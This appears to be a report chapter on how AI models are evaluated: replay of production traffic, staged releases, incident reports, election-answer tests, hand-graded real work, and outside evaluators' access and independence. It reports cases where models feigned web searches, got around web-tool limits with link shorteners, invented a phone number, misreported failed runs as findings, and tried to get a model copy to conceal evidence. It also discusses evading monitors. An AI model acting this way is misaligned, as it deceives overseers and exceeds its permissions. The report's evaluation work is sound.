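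Replay was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that rates would not change, but they were no more accurate on average. Replay did better when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2.

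To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The rates in these replays should have matched the real ones, so any difference had to come from the replay software, not from a change in what users asked. Flaws in the software accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team has since fixed what it suspects was the main fault.

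Models rarely classify replayed conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones. However, the replayed conversations were GPT-5.2's own. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies do not sound like its own.

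Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from the imitated one. It chose the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the imitating model had none of these aids. However, the team had tuned the imitation against this third model, so a different model might tell them apart more often.

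Only someone who holds the usage logs can observe agents in real use. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed identifying details. It also excluded enterprise accounts, use through the API (the interface for outside developers) and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect customers, but they also remove many of the settings where agents do consequential work.

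Outsiders can try public chat data as a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions of real-world misalignment were off by a factor of about three on average. They were much worse for six kinds of failure connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting whether a job is finished, with errors about 37 times larger than for the other kinds by one measure.

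### Running the new model unseen

Replay uses old requests. In shadow running, a company instead sends each live request to both the old and new models but shows the customer only the old model's answer. Evaluators can then compare two answers to the same request, based on the same up-to-date records.

The hidden agent must not act, or the customer might receive two refunds. Its attempts to pay must go to a dummy service that records them and returns a plausible reply. The customer responds to the old model's answer, so after one step the hidden agent is following a conversation it did not take part in. Shadow running is therefore good evidence about single decisions but weaker evidence about long tasks.

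Whoever operates the product can do this, including a business that only rents the model. It roughly doubles the computing cost and sends customers' data to a second system, which may belong to a different supplier.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the company gives the new model to a small share of its customers, perhaps 1 percent, and compares their results with everyone else's. These customers react to the new model, and its actions have real consequences. If the company picks these customers at random, it can attribute a difference in results to the model with some confidence. Volunteers or employees are safer early users, but they may be more skilled or more forgiving than most customers.

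Comparisons of the two groups should cover the same days. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than they changed between that model and the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A company that compared this month's complaints with last month's could easily blame a new model for an increase caused by a change in what customers were asking.

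A small release reveals common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose a product handles a million tasks a day and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, go to the new model. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would then occur about once a day, and on 37 percent of days it would not occur. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the new model fails twice as often as the old one, the company would need about 235,000 tasks from each model, which would take more than three weeks.

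The company also has to decide in advance what would make it stop the release. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that evaluation results should directly determine decisions such as whether to release a system or roll it back. Rolling back is easy if the old model is still running, but it does not reverse a wrong payment or recover a leaked file. Early users bear that risk and may not know they are part of a trial.

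### Sampling live transcripts

After a full release, developers can sample conversations and compare the results with their forecasts or with earlier models. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations were about elections or voting, around 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002 percent broke the company's election rules. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, the last two figures would be only about 25 and 5 conversations, so the smallest is a rough estimate.

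Because reading people's conversations is intrusive, Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Insights, has Claude answer a researcher's questions about each conversation and shows the researcher only categories and percentages. In a pilot, three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each used the tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. An evaluator who tests only inconsequential tasks would miss much of what matters to these users.

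Privacy protection also makes mistakes harder to find. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the originals to check. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive.

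### Collecting incident reports

Investigating incidents does not depend entirely on the developer, because users, companies, journalists and affected outsiders can all report a failure. An investigator compares what the agent did with what it should have done, then looks for the cause. Incident reports are especially useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, a failure few evaluators would have written a test for.

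Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers have to rely largely on its own account.

Reports alone also cannot show how often a problem occurs. Ten complaints about refunds might come from a thousand tasks or ten million, and a rise in complaints may only mean that more people are using the agent.

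### Wrong answers before an election

Outsiders who lack a developer's records can still test its product with realistic questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on one such test before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned researchers to test seven AI products, including chatbots and Google's AI search features, using questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

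*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the nonprofit's finding that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time, against 14 percent for the same questions in English.

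Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable. Meta and Google had made the same objection to an earlier election test, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

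The objection is reasonable in principle, since most voters use the website or the app. But the nonprofit compared the web and API versions, while Anthropic only suggested that they might differ. The strength of the nonprofit's evidence depends on how many answers it compared. If Claude's error rate were 33 percent through the API and 23 percent on the web, researchers would need roughly 300 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. They would also have to ask the same questions on the same days, because either product can change without notice. Even if the web version were better, the API result would still matter to people who use products built on the API.

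Estimating how many voters Claude misled would require both its error rate on election questions and the number of people who asked them, and neither side has provided both. The nonprofit measured only the error rate. Anthropic knows how many conversations were about elections but has not published how many of Claude's answers in them were wrong.

NPR also ran its own test, in which all five chatbots refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts. OpenAI replied that the test deliberately sought such a response and did not represent ordinary use. That criticism is fair if the claim is about how often chatbots recommend candidates, but the test still shows that the refusals were easy to get around.

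### Real work, graded by hand

Evaluators without access to users' records can also give agents real work, as Epoch AI does with jobs from its own office. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against criteria it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

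Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every submission, and someone still has to find the mistakes, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that a model can take over 65 percent of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the agent had produced a complete report might have passed this work.

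In the November round, Hong's hand grading gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Again no model met the employee standard on any task, but this is less informative than it sounds, because Epoch had earlier dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If evaluators remove tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks will always be mostly ones that models fail.

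*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for more studies of this general kind. It defines open-world evaluations as those that use long, messy, real-world tasks and have people closely examine a few runs. Evaluators may help the agent past an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the agent would fail at that point.

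One team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, although a person had to step in once after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. Development took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. Someone who checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed this. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, since agents might soon be able to flood the store with submissions.

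These results are detailed, but they are weak evidence about reliability. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. A single success may be enough to warn Apple about spam, because a spammer can keep trying, but not enough for a company that wants to publish its next app this way. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such studies cannot cleanly rank models, since two runs of one model may differ more than two models do. The internet also changes, so nobody can repeat the test exactly a year later.

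Hand grading needs experts, and they may disagree about what counts as good work. Readers also need to know how much a human helper contributed, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting every intervention and releasing the logs. The small studies are useful for finding what a benchmark's grader missed, but benchmarks remain better for comparing many models under the same conditions.

### Why production data cannot replace tests

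The most serious failures are usually too rare to find by sampling. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including one. Evaluators can find such failures sooner, and so alert the developer before customers encounter them, by creating the conditions that make them likely. AISI did this with its simulated supply-chain attacks.

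Observation may also reveal a problem too late. In AISI's July incident, the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action. A developer cannot responsibly wait for real attacks to show whether its model can break into company networks.

A count of failures leaves out those that nobody notices. A voter who misses a deadline may never learn that a chatbot gave the wrong date. If customers report one wrong refund in five, ten reports suggest about 50 errors, but if they report one in fifty, ten reports suggest about 500. Automated monitors also miss failures, and they record nothing while switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were inactive for 11 months. A count of blocked requests could not have revealed any misuse in those chats.

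Production data also covers only what people have tried so far. Last year's users did not have this year's tools, and skilled attackers may not have appeared yet. Williams and colleagues therefore present replay as a supplement to stress tests rather than a substitute.

Traffic can still make safety claims easier to check. Williams and colleagues propose that developers state before release how often they expect each kind of misbehaviour and publish the measured rates afterwards. A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21 would then be public. But the developer holds most of the data, and in this study OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the graders and measured the outcomes. Someone outside the company would need access to the same traffic to confirm the result.

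## What can evaluators outside the developer not establish?

A developer holds usage logs, the model's weights, records of how it trained the model, and reports of what its own agents have done inside the company. Outside evaluators see only as much of this as the developer agrees to share, which limits the claims they can support.

### What each level of access adds

The table runs from the least access to the most, although a developer may grant these kinds of access in any combination.

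| Access | A claim it makes possible | A claim still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Users can get a certain kind of dangerous help from the product | The underlying model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Early access | The model has a fault that the developer could fix before release | The released version behaves the same way |
| Reduced safeguards | The model can do a task that the product would refuse | The model was trying its best |
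| Full reasoning traces | A failed run was a refusal or a misunderstanding | A model with innocent-looking traces is hiding nothing |
| Model internals | A little extra training brings out an ability that prompts did not | The developer's training did not teach the model to hide misconduct |
| Training information | The model saw the test's questions during training | Agents inside the company behave as they do in tests |
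| Internal deployments and incidents | The company's monitors caught certain kinds of misconduct | The monitors missed nothing serious |

Access to internals can be shallow or deep. With shallow access, evaluators can see the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model has to answer a question with a single word and gives a harmful answer 3 percent of the time. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 sampled answers, but evaluators who can see the probabilities need to ask only once. Seeing the probabilities saves much less work in long agent runs, where the outcome depends on thousands of tokens. With deep access, evaluators can train the model further or alter its internal activity. Because nobody can try every possible prompt, these methods may uncover abilities that questioning would miss, as well as behaviours that only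 a hidden trigger sets off.

How a model was trained can change what a test result means, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. This partly reassured METR, which reasoned that a company that catches and reports overt misconduct would probably catch worse tendencies too. But a later model with fewer incidents might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. It matters whether the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, since that could teach a model to keep such reasoning out of its trace. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding this. It also concluded that a conventional pre-release test cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

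METR's reassurance is open to question because a monitor that catches clumsy misconduct may still miss misconduct that a model hides well. A list of detected incidents cannot show how often the monitor misses it.

### The EU code and three levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not spell out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

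- **Access Level 1:** Evaluators can send the model prompts and read its output, known as black-box access. They get minimal information, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards.
- **Access Level 2:** Evaluators get partial, or grey-box, access to the model's workings, such as token probabilities and the ability to train it on their own data. They also get more information, such as how accurate the safety filters are.
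- **Access Level 3:** Evaluators get full, or white-box, access to the model's internal activity, along with detailed information about its training data and the company's own tests. The weights can stay on the developer's servers.

The taxonomy counts access to a version of the model without safety training, and to its full reasoning traces, as black-box access. An evaluator can therefore have much more access than a customer and still know little about how the model works.

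Charnock and colleagues interpret their levels as corresponding to three standards in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), and they expect those standards to change. They suggest that the first level might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and that the third might suit a model with a sudden jump in ability. But someone has to decide how large the jump is before the evaluation starts. If the developer decides, a model that it mistakes for a minor update will get the least thorough test.

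More of one kind of access also cannot fully replace another. An evaluator with complete documents about the training data may still miss a hidden trigger that examining the model's internals would reveal, and deep access is of little use to an evaluator with only a few days. The taxonomy was written for capability tests, so it is less useful to an evaluator who wants to know what a company's own agents are doing.

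### Three sets of terms

METR has worked with no company involvement, under a confidentiality agreement, and inside several companies at once.

A developer has the least control over an evaluation when it takes no part in it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement, so no agreement allowed a developer to redact or block them. METR also had no confidential information from those developers.

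METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. It received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the full reasoning traces, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. There was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

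If a company has the right to block alarming conclusions without readers finding out, a reassuring report is weaker evidence, even if the company never uses that right. Readers would expect to see mostly reassuring conclusions whatever the evaluators had found.

The Frontier Risk Report gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI less control. They could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But each company could redact its own non-public information, and METR mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If companies with worse practices are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than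 it is.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its independence, and was one reason it offered the silent exit and contested few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong. But readers probably can't learn from the report which company had the weakest protections.

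Terms have differed even between evaluations of the same company. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what METR had redacted, including some long extracts from reasoning traces, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. Such statements help, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what mattered.

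### The Anthropic assessment

METR's evaluators saw far more than the public did in their November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

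Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can still examine METR's main published estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

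Outsiders can test only released models, which provide the weaker part of the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. That interpretation doesn't fit once internal models are included.

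Other conclusions are much harder to check. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and by Mowshowitz's account it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. The finding about bottlenecks may matter more than the estimate of current speed because it concerns future progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's scientific judgment as well as its honesty.

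The access was still useful to the public. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report from August described the speed-up of its research from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close to 2 the company's own estimate was.

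### What a critical reader can find

Outside evaluators can also check a developer's reasoning without running a test. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

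METR said publicly that Anthropic's published case for safety was inadequate. The conclusion could still be true despite the weak argument, but METR's criticism is good evidence that outside reviewers do not simply approve what they receive.

Reviewers with confidential access can also compare what a company knows with what it publishes. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy and described the redactions in the public version. It found the evidence generally clear. METR had a narrower job in its later review. In an updated version of that review, it explains that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

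A document review is limited by the quality of the documents. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Such a reviewer can notice a bad inference but may be unable to notice an incident that the company left out. An unfavourable review also does not oblige the company to do anything.

### Too little time and too few people

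The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's time-horizon measurements alone usually take one to two weeks, so a week can be too short even for an existing test, and it leaves no time to design a new one or repeat runs that went wrong. A longer period, however, delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work, so that their results describe a version nobody will use.

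Evaluators who are short of time rely more on the developer's results. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 through an API for 10 business days and ran a few tests. It based its preliminary assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Such an assessment can show whether the company's evidence supports its claims. It is much weaker evidence that the company's scores are correct, since a small outside team could not repeat 212 benchmarks in two weeks.

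Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given time, can also use up the days available for testing. Ten attempts at AISI's network attack simulation, The Last Ones, could use a billion tokens at 100 million tokens each. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, that would take about a week. The computing would cost only about $850 at the price The Decoder reported. But some tests need many more runs. At $10 a run, the 30,000 clean runs needed to rule out misconduct that occurs once in 10,000 runs would cost $300,000.

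*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR's work. Refusing developers' money removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the free tokens it accepts, because without them it would have to pay for its tests or run fewer.

A shortage of staff may limit outside evaluators most. A statement in *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the assessments that companies and governments request. More access would not solve this, and might make it worse by giving the same few people more to examine.

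A company's terms of use may forbid evaluators who have no agreement with it from attempting the attacks that a safeguard test requires. Its monitors cannot easily distinguish a researcher who asks for malicious code from a criminal who does, so the company may suspend the researcher's account. The public version may also be less capable than the one that selected organisations receive, or may pass dangerous requests to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 did after its redeployment. An outsider's failure to get an attack from such a product is weak evidence of what the restricted model could do for someone with full access.

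### Why developers hold things back

Developers worry that evaluators will leak information or have it stolen. An evaluator who can probe the safety filters learns how to get past them, and notes on the filters' weaknesses would be useful to an attacker. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

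The security worry is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a part METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security.

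However, most of these risks are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators study a model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, with accounts that expire and logs of what each person did. Especially sensitive documents can stay in a reading room at the company. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Setting up these controls takes staff time, which small developers may find harder to spare, but standard terms would reduce the negotiation.

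Disputes over trade secrets are often about what evaluators may publish, not what they may see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It instead proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

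Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for evaluators simply to certify a company's claims, and that they should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary, and notes that METR's report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

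The two positions are hardest to reconcile when the same evidence is useful for both safety and competition. Cotra wants companies to publish their safety work in enough detail for others to copy it. A description of how a company monitors its agents could serve that purpose without making anyone's models more capable, but evidence about why a company's research has sped up could show competitors how to speed up theirs. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore plausible, but a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which explanation applies to a particular redaction. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check whether the first had interpreted the evidence fairly.

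### How independent is METR?

An evaluator's independence matters more when the evidence is secret, because readers have to rely on the evaluator's word. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

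Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria cover financial ties more clearly than friendships. An evaluator that needs a company's permission each time it examines the company's systems arguably depends on it operationally.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, but METR cannot compel a company to give it access, and Anthropic, which invited it, could end the arrangement. The argument is less convincing as a prediction that METR will go easy on Anthropic, because METR seems able to embarrass a company that gives it access. It had already criticised the February Risk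 Report when Gyges wrote, and in November, shortly before a planned sale of shares, it published an estimate of acceleration that was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's public statement.

### Governments, laws and open weights

Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators. AISI could read the reasoning of the monitor that protected GPT-5.6, and CAISI may receive models with reduced safeguards. But CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government testing also does not guarantee that results become public, since CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. The two kinds of evaluator are not entirely separate, because METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

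The EU code gives evaluators specific terms to ask for, especially 20 business days to do their work. METR had half that with Mythos 5.1. The code's weakness is the word "appropriate", which a company can interpret as black-box access with minimal information. If regulators adopted something like Charnock and colleagues' access levels, both sides would at least know what a company had failed to provide. The code would still apply only to companies that sign it.

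Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in a US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty prevents developers from quietly withdrawing from outside evaluation. What else the audits add will depend on what auditors may see, who chooses them and how much they can publish. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy could approve a company whose policy is poor. Because developers release several models a year, an annual audit would also be better suited to reviewing a company's procedures than to testing each model before release. Until 2028, outsiders will still rely mostly on voluntary access.

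Anyone with enough computing power can examine the internals of an open-weight model, train it further and publish the results without permission, a confidentiality agreement or a deadline. Open-weight models are therefore the best place to develop methods that need deep access and to find out how much black-box tests miss. Researchers could test a model through prompts alone, then examine its internals and count the abilities they had missed. They could not assume that they would miss the same share of a closed model's abilities, because it may differ in size and training. The weights also do not show which data the developer used or what the developer's own agents have done inside the company.
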